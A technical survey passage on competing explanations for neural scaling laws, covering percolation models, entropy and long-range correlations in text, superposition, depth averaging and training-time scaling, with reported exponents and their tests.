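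An ideal model uses each additional parameter where it reduces the loss most. If single clusters are easy to fit, the model moves down the list quickly, and the loss depends on how many clusters it reaches, as in the quantization model. If they are hard to fit, most of the parameters go to the largest few, and the loss falls with the exponent of a single surface. For a ReLU network both exponents equal 1, so it is on the boundary between the two cases. For scaling with data, the exponent from the list of clusters is α/(1+α), or 0.5, and it dominates because it is smaller than 1. When p is above p_c, one giant cluster contains most of the data and only the surface picture applies.

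Both predicted exponents are larger than those measured for language models. However, Brill's N is the number of independent degrees of freedom, and it is an open question how many of these a network with a given number of parameters has.

This model is the closest in the group to the physics of critical points, because it takes its exponents from a universality class instead of fitting them. But a universal exponent can't easily explain why α differs between datasets. The model also requires p to be near p_c, and it has no mechanism that would bring p there. Brill suggests that people unknowingly select datasets near this threshold, because data far below it are close to random and not worth learning, while data far above it have too many dimensions to learn efficiently.

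The experiments tested the derivation but not its assumptions about the structure of data. Brill simulated clusters of 300 to 30 million sites and predicted the value at each new site from its nearest neighbour in the training set. He gave the program each site's cluster and the exact distances within that cluster. Over 50 random repetitions, the loss closely followed the predicted curves once he had fitted a separate constant for each cluster to set how many examples counted as one degree of freedom.

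The value α = 1 also depends on whether one counts clusters or sites. The rank of a cluster is normally the number of clusters at least as large, which on a grid falls with cluster size s as s^(-3/2). The k-th largest cluster would then have a size proportional to k^(-2/3), which shrinks too slowly for the sum of the sizes to converge, and the predicted law would not follow. Brill's formula counts sites instead, which gives large clusters more weight. This is correct for the simulations because each simulated cluster grows from a starting site, and a site picked at random is more likely to lie in a large cluster.

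*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) extends the same model to explain the features that networks learn. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026), Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson fixed p at the critical value and gave each cluster an internal hierarchy. They built each cluster by joining its sites in random order. Each merger created a hidden variable shared by all the sites it joined, much as "mammal" covers both cats and whales. After training networks on these data, they could recover the hidden variables from weighted sums of the activations, so the networks had learned the hierarchy as well as the outputs.

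Their method of generating data follows the usual count of clusters. Each new example starts a new cluster with probability 1/3, however many examples there are already. A learner that can only handle clusters in its training data would keep failing on a third of new examples, so its loss would level off instead of following a power law towards zero.

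## The view that measured statistics of language are enough

Most of the accounts so far begin with an imagined dataset, built from latent components, a smooth surface or a list of skills, which is then compared with real data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead measure two properties of a real body of text and use them to predict α_D, with a formula that has no adjustable constants. They compare the prediction with the loss of language models trained on the same text.

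The first property is how much a longer context helps predict the next token. The second is how quickly the statistical association between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows.

### Entropy and Hilberg's hypothesis

Almost any noun can follow the word "of", but after "the capital of" the next word is probably the name of a place. The conditional entropy H_n measures how much uncertainty about the next token remains, on average, for a reader who has seen the previous n tokens and knows the statistics of the language perfectly. It is therefore the lowest test loss any model could reach with n tokens of context. As n grows, H_n never rises, and it falls towards a floor, H_∞, which is the uncertainty that no amount of context removes.

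*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) traces such measurements to Claude Shannon, who in 1951 asked people to guess the next letter of an English passage. Their uncertainty fell as they saw more letters, up to about 100, and Shannon estimated that it would level off at between 0.6 and 1 bit per letter. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg used the same data to argue that it keeps falling toward zero. He proposed that the total entropy of a passage grows only as the square root of its length, so that 400 letters contain twice as much information as 100. The uncertainty about the next letter then falls as n^(-1/2), where n is the number of letters already seen.

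The modern form of Hilberg's hypothesis allows for a floor and leaves the exponent open:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^-γ

Hilberg's value of 0.5 for γ was based on passages of at most 100 letters. Later researchers estimated the entropy with compression programs, which shorten a text more the better they predict it. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) reports that this method gives a γ of about 0.2 on corpora of around a billion tokens, with little difference between languages or between alphabetic and ideographic scripts. Language models predict text better than compression programs and can use more of the preceding text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used them and found that in many English texts the entropy keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters.

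### Correlations between distant tokens

Suppose "king" and "queen" each make up one token in 10,000. If their positions were unrelated, one in 100 million pairs of tokens five positions apart would be "king" followed by "queen". In real stories the pair is more common, and the excess frequency is the covariance of the two tokens at distance five.

Cagnetta and colleagues compute this covariance for every pair of tokens in a vocabulary of 8,192, which gives a table of 67 million numbers for each distance n. They summarise each table by its largest singular value, a measure of the strongest single pattern of association in it. Their second hypothesis is that this value falls as n^-β. (This β has no connection with the critical exponent of the same name.)

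Correlations in text could plausibly decay as a power law because text has a nested structure of sentences, paragraphs and chapters. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) notes that nested structures typically produce this kind of decay. If each token depended only on the few before it, the correlations would decay exponentially.

### From two decays to one exponent

A training set is a finite sample, so it contains accidental associations as well as real ones. When a model estimates the frequency of a pair from D tokens, its estimate is off by about D^(-1/2), the usual random error of an average. The strongest real association at distance n stands out from this noise only if

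n^-β > c·D^(-1/2)

where c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary. Solving for D shows that a model needs about n^(2β) tokens of training data, up to a constant, before it can start to use tokens n places back. Solving for n gives the longest usable context n*:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

A model that relied on tokens further back than n* would mostly be fitting accidents of its training set.

If the model used everything within this context perfectly and ignored the rest, its loss would be H_n*. In practice it does somewhat worse:

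L(D) ≈ H_n* + loss from imperfect use of the tokens within n*

More data can therefore reduce the loss in two ways, by lengthening the usable context or by improving the predictions within it. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that models learn to use newly visible context quickly, so that its length is the bottleneck. Hilberg's hypothesis then gives

L(D) − H_∞ ∝ (n*)^-γ ∝ D^(-γ/(2β))

and so

α_D = γ/(2β)

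The 2 comes from the square root in the sampling noise. The exponent is larger when entropy falls quickly with added context (a large γ) and when associations weaken slowly with distance (a small β).

They also work out what happens if the assumption fails. Suppose the loss from using a given distance imperfectly shrinks as D^-δ once that distance becomes usable. The sum of these losses over all distances within n* then falls as a power of D, with an exponent equal to the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). The formula therefore still holds if δ is the larger of the two. Otherwise, the model's usable context grows faster than its ability to exploit it, and δ becomes the scaling exponent, so the two statistics of the text would no longer determine the result.

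### Measuring γ and β

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on Wikipedia articles from WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Estimating β only required counting pairs of tokens. On TinyStories, the correlations follow a power law over a broad range of distances, and they fitted it between 1 and 200 tokens. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens, with a bump at around 10, and a different power law beyond that. They fitted the first power law using six points and disregarded the bump.

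γ can't be measured by counting, because a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens gives about 550 billion possible three-token contexts, and nearly all of them never occur in any corpus. The researchers therefore trained language models and recorded the loss separately for each context length. A model's loss with n tokens of context can't be lower than H_n, and it approaches H_n as the training set grows. For short contexts, the loss had stopped falling by the largest training sets, so they fitted γ to those lengths, which were 1 to 16 tokens for TinyStories. On WikiText, the loss had levelled off only for the first few context lengths, and the estimate uses three of them.

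This procedure weakens the claim that the theory predicts α_D from the text alone, since the researcher first has to train a good model on that text. But it isn't circular, because it needs only one model, and γ describes how that model's loss varies with context, whereas α_D describes how loss varies with the amount of training data. On TinyStories, several kinds of network gave matching curves, including the non-Transformer Mamba, and so did infini-gram, which predicts the next token by looking up matching passages in the corpus.

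| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted α_D | Fitted α_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The last column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for fits to the eight smallest training sets.

On TinyStories, the prediction means that ten times more data multiplies the usable context length by about 3.7 and cuts the excess loss (the part above the floor) by about 35 per cent. On WikiText, the same increase multiplies the usable context length by 3.4 and cuts the excess loss by 28 per cent. Halving the excess loss takes about 42 times more data on TinyStories and about 140 times more on WikiText.

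### Testing the predicted exponent

To test the formula, Cagnetta and colleagues needed training runs in which data were the only bottleneck. They trained GPT-2-style models on both corpora and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, all from scratch. At each dataset size they searched for the best training settings and checked whether a larger model would do better. About 98 million parameters were enough for the GPT-2-style models on TinyStories, while on WikiText they tried up to 600 million. The models usually went through the same data 8 to 20 times.

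The fitted exponents agree with the predictions on both corpora. No earlier theory had achieved this for a language model trained on real text. The agreement on TinyStories depends somewhat on the range of the fit. Fitting the five smallest training sets gives an interval of 0.177 to 0.195, which is within the predicted range of 0.172 to 0.198. Fitting all twelve gives 0.149 to 0.175, which barely overlaps the predicted range.

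The WikiText prediction is too uncertain to test the theory stringently. Its range of 0.116 to 0.166 means that halving the excess loss could take between 65 and nearly 400 times more data. The fitted exponents for the two corpora differ in the predicted direction, but the predictions differ by only about one and a half times their combined uncertainty. These results from two corpora are therefore not enough to overturn the judgement Simon and colleagues made two months later, that no theory reliably predicts exponents across realistic settings.

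The second test is more demanding because it concerns whole curves. Let L_n(D) be the loss on tokens that the model predicts from exactly n earlier ones. The curves for different n lie far apart, since a longer context allows a lower loss but needs more data before it becomes useful. The theory implies that they are all copies of a single curve:

L_n(D) ∝ n^-γ · ℓ(D/n^(2β))

where the function ℓ is the same for every n. With the TinyStories exponents, the curve for 16 tokens of context should match the curve for 4 tokens after a shift by a factor of 11 in data and 1.6 in loss. Physicists use this kind of test, called a scaling collapse, near critical points, where measurements at different temperatures fall on one curve once each axis has been rescaled by the right power.

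The collapse worked for GPT-2-style models on both corpora. It became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its measured range, or moved γ outside 0.31 to 0.34 on TinyStories. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because an accidental match in α_D alone would not line up dozens of separate curves. However, Cagnetta and colleagues judged the collapse by eye. The LLaMA-style models are also an exception, because their curves line up best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply an α_D of 0.25, but their total loss is compatible with 0.185, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

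### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation concerns the loss above the floor H_∞, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both γ and α_D to the loss itself, without subtracting a floor, which can make the exponents look too small. For example, if the entropy is 1 + 2n^(-1/2) nats, it falls from 3 nats at n = 1 to 1.5 nats at n = 16, and a straight line through these points on a logarithmic chart has a slope of 0.25, half the true γ. Theory and experiment could still agree, because if the loss tracks H_n* as the data grow, a γ that is too small over some range of contexts predicts an α_D that is too small over the corresponding range of data. But neither exponent would be safe to extrapolate. A floor would also help explain why the fitted exponent on TinyStories drifts down as the training sets get larger.

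The theory assumes that the network learns fast. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this assumption on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens. For each context length, they used training sets at least ten times larger than the threshold at which that context becomes usable, and measured how fast the remaining loss shrank. It always shrank faster than D^-0.185, as the theory requires. They didn't check longer contexts, which would require much larger training sets.

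Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to fail the assumption, because the number of possible contexts grows so fast with n and these models can't learn to ignore irrelevant differences between contexts. If they are right, feature learning is essential, and the fixed features of the spectral models would give the wrong exponent for language. They compare the deep networks that satisfy the assumption to a universality class, in which the exponent would depend on the dataset and the architecture would affect only the constants. This is closer to the behavior of critical points than most of the rival accounts are, although the exponent still changes from one corpus to the next.

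The use of pairwise correlations is also open to doubt, because a combination of tokens can carry information that none of them carries alone. In the three-bit parity tasks of Michaud and colleagues, each bit is uncorrelated with the answer, so pairwise correlations would not reveal the pattern however large the dataset, yet networks learn the task. The step from visible correlations to usable context therefore relies on pairwise and more complicated associations in language becoming detectable together. Cagnetta and colleagues concede that this doesn't hold for every kind of data and network, since convolutional networks can do better than the theory's limit on some artificial hierarchical languages.

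The tests cover only usable contexts of up to a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial language models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. If the usable context were 30 tokens and the WikiText exponent continued to apply, 100,000 times more data would lengthen it to about 14,000 tokens. But the correlations in WikiText already change slope at about 32 tokens, so the theory implies that α_D should change once the usable context grows past that point. It also implies that the loss should stop improving in this way when n* reaches the longest context the model can accept. Both are clear predictions of where the simple law fails, and the second is a new explanation for a plateau. The theory does not predict α_N or the corresponding exponent for computing power.

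### From Zipf's law to a limit on scaling

Dębowski also starts from Hilberg's hypothesis but reaches scaling laws without using correlations. His argument is a chain of four statistical laws, each following from the one before under stated assumptions.

The first is Zipf's law, which says that the probability of the k-th most common word is proportional to k^(-1/b) for some b between 0 and 1. The second is Heaps' law, which says that the number of distinct words in the first t tokens of a text grows as t^b, so the share of tokens that are new words falls as t^-(1−b). If b is 0.8, a text ten times as long contains about 6.3 times as many distinct words.

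Hilberg's hypothesis follows if every new item brings some information that the reader couldn't have predicted. Dębowski shows this with a toy source of text called the Santa Fe process, which Hutter later rediscovered for his memorising learner. Each token consists of a number k, drawn from Zipf's law, and the answer to question k. A coin toss fixes each answer permanently. The reader has to guess the answer only when the question is new, so the average surprise above the floor falls at the same rate as the share of new items. This is Hilberg's hypothesis with γ = 1 − b.

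The last step is a limit on what any learner can do. A model trained on D tokens can't know more about new text than those tokens reveal, and its parameters can store only a finite amount of information. Dębowski derives from this that

α_D ≤ 1 − b and α_N ≤ (1 − b)/b

Dębowski takes b = 0.8 from compression experiments, which gives upper limits of 0.2 for the data exponent and 0.25 for the model-size exponent. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 and 0.076, which are far below these limits. For the Santa Fe process, the exponents equal the two limits, as in the quantization model, so α_D is smaller than α_N. Kaplan and colleagues found the reverse, but Dębowski cites later experiments in which α_D is smaller. He also warns that the number of parameters is a poor measure of stored information, because a parameter can hold more or fewer bits depending on its precision.

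The limit on α_D fits well with the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. Dębowski's argument treats the whole training set as one very long context, over which an ideal learner's loss falls with the exponent γ. The formula γ/(2β) stays below this limit as long as β is greater than 1/2. At β = 1/2, the usable context n* would grow in proportion to D, and at smaller β it would eventually exceed the length of the training set. The comparison is loose because the two theories define γ differently. Dębowski's learner starts without the facts in the text, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues estimate H_n with models already trained on the corpus.

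The Santa Fe process also shows that a power law in data can arise without any growth in usable context. In its simplest version, once the coin tosses are fixed, each token is independent of all the others, so correlations are zero at every distance and context is useless. The loss still falls as a power of D because new questions keep appearing in the data. Real text contains rare facts as well as long-range structure. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, a long tail of such facts would slow learning within the usable context, and it would set the exponent if δ fell below γ/(2β). This is least likely in a corpus like TinyStories, which has a small vocabulary and simple plots. The same check on text full of names and dates would be more informative.

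### Longer contexts and larger models

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the whole test yet, but other researchers have measured the quantities it uses. The most extensive work is by Lufkin and colleagues, who estimated the entropy of historical books and long scientific documents using Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. Because the floor of the loss is unknown, they measured how much the loss falls when the context doubles from n to 2n tokens. The floor cancels in this difference, which should also decrease as n^-γ.

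The power law held over three orders of magnitude in context length, with no sign of levelling off. The exponent γ was between 0.27 and 0.38, depending on the model and the type of text, and a second method gave values about 0.06 higher. With a γ of 0.3, each doubling of the context improves prediction 81 per cent as much as the previous one. These results extend Hilberg's hypothesis far beyond the 16 tokens over which Cagnetta and colleagues fitted it, with similar values of γ. Lufkin and colleagues did not measure how the loss depends on the amount of training data, so they did not test the link between γ and α_D at this scale.

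They also found that a single power law does not fit computer code or formal proofs written in the language Lean. In code, each doubling of the context up to about a kilobyte helps by roughly the same amount, while in Lean proofs the benefit of each doubling first rises and then falls. If the usable context sets the loss, a model of code should at first improve by a constant amount, rather than by a constant factor, each time its training data increase tenfold. Training models on code at several dataset sizes would be a good test of the theory, because it predicts a departure from the usual scaling law.

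Some evidence suggests that β varies less than γ. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) reports that the influence of earlier words falls roughly as the inverse of their distance in ten corpora, with a mean exponent of 1.04. This influence is a different quantity from the correlation that defines β. If β were close to 1 in general, α_D would be about half of γ, and measuring γ would be enough to predict it.

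The origin of the two power laws remains unsettled. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives the slow decay of entropy from a physics model of random grammars. Its fit to measured curves is mostly excellent, but for Qwen and Llama models the entropy keeps falling at long contexts, where the theory predicts that it starts to level off. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) cautions that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the apparent power law could be an effect of limited samples. Power laws in the text may not be necessary for neural scaling laws, since Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws*, obtained scaling laws from data that lacked such power laws.

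The most direct criticism comes from *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026). Liu and Gore accept that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 describe the early training of large language models, but argue that the loss later falls faster, with an exponent of about 1/3. For DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla models, the original fit gave an α_D of 0.28 and a later refit gave 0.37. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right in different regimes. Early in training, a model spreads its predictions over many tokens, and the statistics of the data determine the exponent. Later, its predictions become sharply peaked, and the mathematics of the output layer determines the exponent instead.

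The gap between 0.14 and 0.28 doesn't refute the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, because the two measurements differ in more than scale. The Chinchilla fits subtract a floor, which raises the exponent. Large models also see most of their data only once, so training on a larger dataset means taking more training steps. Liu and Gore believe that most of the improvement comes from the extra steps, not the extra text. Cagnetta and colleagues went through each dataset many times and tuned the number of passes, so their α_D comes much closer to isolating the effect of new text. Deciding between the two explanations would require measuring γ and β on a large model's training text, then varying the number of training steps separately from the amount of text.

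## The view that scaling laws do not need power laws in the data

In nearly every account so far, the scaling exponent comes from a property of the data, such as the slope of a spectrum, the dimension of a surface or the statistics of a text. In a newer group of theories, the relevant microscopic properties are those of the network and the way it learns. If these theories are right, heavy-tailed data may be common but not the reason that loss follows a power law.

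### Random walks on graphs

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov removed the power laws from the data. In *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws*, they built a random graph of 8,192 nodes by linking every pair of nodes with the same small probability. The graph had 53,292 links, which gave each node about 13 neighbours on average. They then trained a two-layer Transformer to predict the next node in random walks on the graph, treating each node as a token. Each step of a walk moves to one of the current node's neighbours, all equally likely, so the best possible prediction gives those neighbours equal probability and every other node zero.

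These data have none of the heavy tails that earlier theories rely on. The nodes appear about equally often, the eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix follow a semicircle, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially. The loss above its floor still fell as a power of both model size and data, with an average α_N of 1.03 and an average α_D of 0.75. Exponential curves fit worse than power laws, with a squared error about 7 times larger for model size and 24 times larger for data.

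Part of this result is unsurprising, because sampling noise alone can produce a power law in D. A program that only counted how often each node follows each other node would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D. This is the variance-limited case of Bahri and colleagues, and it needs no power law in the data. But this case doesn't explain why the Transformer's loss fell more slowly than 1/D, or why it also fell as a power of N.

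The results were similar on a graph where the number of links per node followed a power law, so that a few nodes had very many, although the fit for model size was slightly worse. The size of the graph had a larger effect. With 1,000 nodes and 5,000 links, α_N was 0.67 and α_D was 0.68. The scaling law therefore kept its form without power laws in the data, but its exponents still depended on what the network had to learn.

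### From word pairs to natural language

In a random walk, the next token depends only on the current one. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore trained two-layer Transformers on a series of texts progressively closer to real language. The simplest is a walk on a graph of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, with probabilities taken from the pairs of adjacent tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The next texts were generated by small Transformers that they had trained on FineWeb-Edu, and the last is FineWeb-Edu itself. The loss floor falls along the series because each text is more predictable from its context than the one before.

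| Training data | Estimated floor (nats) | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks based on token pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer Transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer Transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural language | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponent for model size, α_N, halves along the series, while the exponent for data, α_D, changes much less. Barkeshli and colleagues describe α_N as falling steadily with complexity, but with the settings in the table, it does not change at the last step. Natural language gave a lower α_N (0.35) only in runs with a longer context, larger batches and a different rule for scaling the initial weights and learning rates with the network's width. In those runs α_D was 0.51, so the training settings can shift an exponent by 0.1 or more.

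The exponent of 0.35 for these two-layer networks, which saw only 100 tokens of context, is close to the 0.34 that DeepMind reported for its Chinchilla models. An exponent of that size therefore does not require great depth or long contexts.

Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that neural scaling laws need a different explanation, and suggest two. Good solutions may become easier to find as networks grow, so that larger networks reach a lower loss in the same number of training steps. Alternatively, a power law may develop in a network's internal activations even when the data have none, which would preserve a version of the spectral view.

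They also warn that the exponents depend on the range of sizes included in the fit, and that the random-graph results required a careful search over learning rates. If networks of every size were trained perfectly, the law for N might even disappear, because small networks can often represent a better solution than the one training finds. In that case, the observed law would reflect the training algorithm more than the data or the network's capacity.

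### Features that share dimensions

The random-walk experiment doesn't identify a mechanism. The most developed candidate starts from a Transformer's width, m, which is how many numbers the network uses internally to represent each token. A language model distinguishes more than 50,000 tokens, and probably many more concepts, with a width of at most several thousand. If each feature corresponds to a direction in an m-dimensional space, only m of them can be perpendicular. Superposition means storing more features than dimensions, so that their directions overlap.

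The overlap of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. In a plane, two vectors can be perpendicular, but a third has to overlap with at least one of them. The most even arrangement of three puts them 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −1/2 and a squared overlap of 1/4. In three dimensions, the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron have squared overlaps of 1/5. In general, the average squared overlap of n vectors in m dimensions is at least

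(n − m)/(m(n − 1))

which approaches 1/m when n is much larger than m.

Vectors in random directions come close to this limit. The squares of a unit vector's m components add up to 1, so each is 1/m on average. If one axis lies along a second vector, the component on that axis is the overlap between the two, and its square also averages 1/m. With a width of 1,000, a typical overlap is about 0.03.

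Suppose that feature j is active with strength 1 and the network reads off feature i, which is inactive. The reading contains a false signal equal to the overlap between the two features, so the squared error is about 1/m, where m is the width. Doubling the width halves this error, regardless of how often each feature occurs.

### Weak and strong superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this idea with a toy model adapted from one built by Anthropic. Each example is a list of up to 10,240 feature strengths, most of them zero. The network compresses the list to m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it, with squared error as the loss. The researchers controlled superposition by changing weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks a network's weights. Ordinary weight decay removed the vectors of rare features, while a reversed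 version pushed every vector towards length 1.

In the weak regime, the network represents roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the quantization model. If the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^-(1+α), the loss falls as m^-α. When the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly, the loss did not follow a clean power law.

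In the strong regime, every feature has a vector, and the loss comes from overlaps between these vectors. The loss fell roughly as 1/m for all three kinds of frequency distribution, and it was lower than in the weak regime at the same width.

The result breaks down when a few features are far more common than the others. At most m(m+1)/2 vectors can all have the same small overlap, so the network can arrange only about m²/2 features well. The rest overlap more strongly, and their total frequency falls as (m²)^-α, or m^-2α. In the simulations, the exponent for width was close to the larger of 1 and 2α, so it is independent of the feature frequencies only while α is below about 0.5. Token frequencies in real text give an α near zero, well within this range. Liu and colleagues found this rule empirically and explained its two extremes, but they did not derive it.

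A second condition is how many features are active at once. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of which were active in each example. In narrow networks, some features had vectors and others were dropped, although nothing in the data distinguished them, and the loss fell only slowly with width. Above a critical width, every feature had a vector and the loss fell roughly as 1/m.

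Guo and colleagues describe this as a phase transition, with the fraction of represented features analogous to magnetisation in a magnet. The critical width is proportional to E·log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features, and it rises when some features are more common than others. One would need E and n for real text to know which side of the transition a language model is on, but there are no reliable estimates of either.

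*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports a similar division for training time, where the exponent depends on the statistics of the data only in the absence of superposition.

### Overlaps in real language models

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features, because the last layer of a language model has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The average squared overlap of these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. After allowing for a floor that could differ between model families and test texts, the loss fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). For the Chinchilla models, the parameter count N grew as m^2.52, so a loss exponent α_N of 0.35 in N corresponds to an exponent of 0.88 in m.

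These numbers are close to the prediction, but the measured overlaps are weaker evidence than they look, because random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Almost any set of well-spread vectors would show this pattern, whether or not the overlaps cause the loss. The larger models were also deeper, so the fitted exponent mixes the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the two effects should be of similar size in well-proportioned models.

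The toy model also differs from a language model because it reproduces its input instead of predicting something new. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the matching exponents as a reason to test whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature statistics.

### Networks as averages

A wider network may also improve by repeating the same computation more times. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to compute y = x². The input is one-dimensional, so the surface theory of Sharma and Kaplan predicts that the loss of a ReLU network falls as N^-4. The loss fell at that rate at first, but soon slowed to N^-1. Networks with a smoother activation function followed N^-1 throughout.

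When they examined the networks, they found that two hidden units with mirror-image weights could approximate the parabola well. A wide network contains many such pairs, and its output can average them. If n sub-networks have independent errors with a mean square of e², the mean squared error of their average is e²/n. The same cancellation keeps the pressure of a gas steady. A network of width 40 did about as well as two networks of width 20 would with their outputs averaged, whereas a network of width 2 did much better than two of width 1. In narrow networks, units combine to fit the parabola, while in wider ones extra width mostly adds more averaging.

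Liu and Tegmark later added a note calling their theory questionable, though they stand by the empirical results. Averaging also can't remove an error that every sub-network shares, as Bordelon and colleagues found in the spectral model. The data still matter because they help determine how much of the error is shared.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to depth. Each layer of a Transformer adds an update to the numbers that represent a token. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers all made similarly small changes for 99.6 per cent of tokens. Deeper models made smaller changes per layer, and successive updates pointed in largely unrelated directions. This doesn't look like a hierarchy in which each layer adds a new level of abstraction.

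Liu and colleagues tested the two remaining explanations, smooth transformation and ensemble averaging, with toy networks that learned to imitate deeper ones. When the deeper network transformed its input smoothly from layer to layer, the loss eventually fell as ℓ^-3, where ℓ is the number of layers. When its layers were unrelated, the toy networks acted as an ensemble and the loss fell as 1/ℓ. A fit to about 200 Chinchilla results gave exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. The depth estimate is imprecise but clearly favours ensemble averaging over smooth transformation. Liu and colleagues can't exclude other mechanisms that produce the same exponent.

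They also left open why layers behave so similarly. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, looked for the reason in attention, the operation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. They trained small networks on artificial data whose spectrum they chose. One task was to find the two examples most similar to a query and average their labels. With ordinary nonlinear attention, the loss above its plateau fell roughly as 1/ℓ for every spectrum they tried, but with linear attention the loss stopped falling after one or two layers.

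On the easier task of copying the label of a single matching example, linear attention produced a power law whose exponent changed with the spectrum. A single layer of nonlinear attention solved the task completely. Peng and colleagues explain that nonlinear attention can focus on the relevant examples, so a network learns strong and weak directions of the data at the same time instead of one after another.

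The spectrum still sets the height of the plateau and the size of the improvement above it. In the main model, each layer makes its own prediction from the same context, and the output is the average of these predictions. The 1/ℓ law therefore follows almost directly from the model's design. Versions closer to a standard Transformer showed similar behaviour, but without a clear theory to explain it.

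### Why training slows down

Width and depth limit what a network can achieve after long training. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a third power law, this one from training itself. A language model gives every token a score, and the softmax function then makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If only one continuation is plausible, its probability should be close to 1, which requires its score to be much higher than the others.

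Suppose the network has already learned the right pattern of scores and only needs to enlarge them. Let s be their overall scale. Most of the remaining loss comes from inputs on which the two best tokens are nearly tied, because there softmax still divides the probability between them. When s doubles, only half as many inputs are close enough to a tie to cause trouble, so the excess loss L is proportional to 1/s. The gradient is then proportional to 1/s², and since training changes s in proportion to the gradient,

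ds/dτ ∝ 1/s²

Here τ is training time, with each step weighted by its learning rate. Solving this gives s ∝ τ^(1/3), and therefore

L ∝ τ^(-1/3)

Halving the excess loss takes eight times as much training. The derivation requires no assumption about how often different features occur, and simulations with power-law inputs gave the same exponent.

This view does assume that the correct distributions are sharply peaked. When the target probabilities in the toy model were nearly equal, the loss fell roughly exponentially. Liu and colleagues calculate from the loss floor in the Chinchilla fit that the distributions in text are peaked enough for a power law. The power law also applies only while the network's scores are much smaller than the ideal scores.

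For four Pythia models, the fitted exponents were between 0.31 and 0.37. But the scores in these models stopped growing partway through training, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in toy networks with weight decay and attributed it to changes in the pattern of scores that their derivation doesn't cover.

### Three exponents in one formula

Yizhou Liu, the lead author of the papers on superposition, depth and training time, combines them in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*. He divides the loss into errors of representation, transformation and training:

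L = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + L_0

The first term comes from overlapping features and the second from averaging over layers. L_0 is the unpredictability of the text, and the other constants depend on the data and the details of the network. Liu proposed the sum by analogy with earlier fits rather than deriving it. He expects it to hold only for large, well-trained models, in which the three errors barely interact.

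The usual scaling laws follow from these terms. A Transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a given parameter count N, the sum of the first two terms is smallest when width and depth are kept in proportion, so each grows as N^(1/3) and the sum falls as N^(-1/3). If training uses each piece of text once, τ is roughly proportional to D, so the third term falls as D^(-1/3). Training compute C is about 6ND, and the best use of it increases N and D in proportion, which makes the excess loss fall as C^(-1/6). Halving the excess loss therefore takes eight times the parameters, eight times the data and 64 times the compute.

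Liu and Gore fixed these exponents in advance and fitted only the constants. The formula described the Chinchilla results well. A version in terms of N and D also fitted Farseer, a separately developed family of models. The Pythia models cover too few widths and depths to test the width and depth terms firmly.

The formula also explains Kaplan and colleagues' earlier finding that a network's shape hardly matters. For Chinchilla, the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the excess loss by less than 5 per cent.

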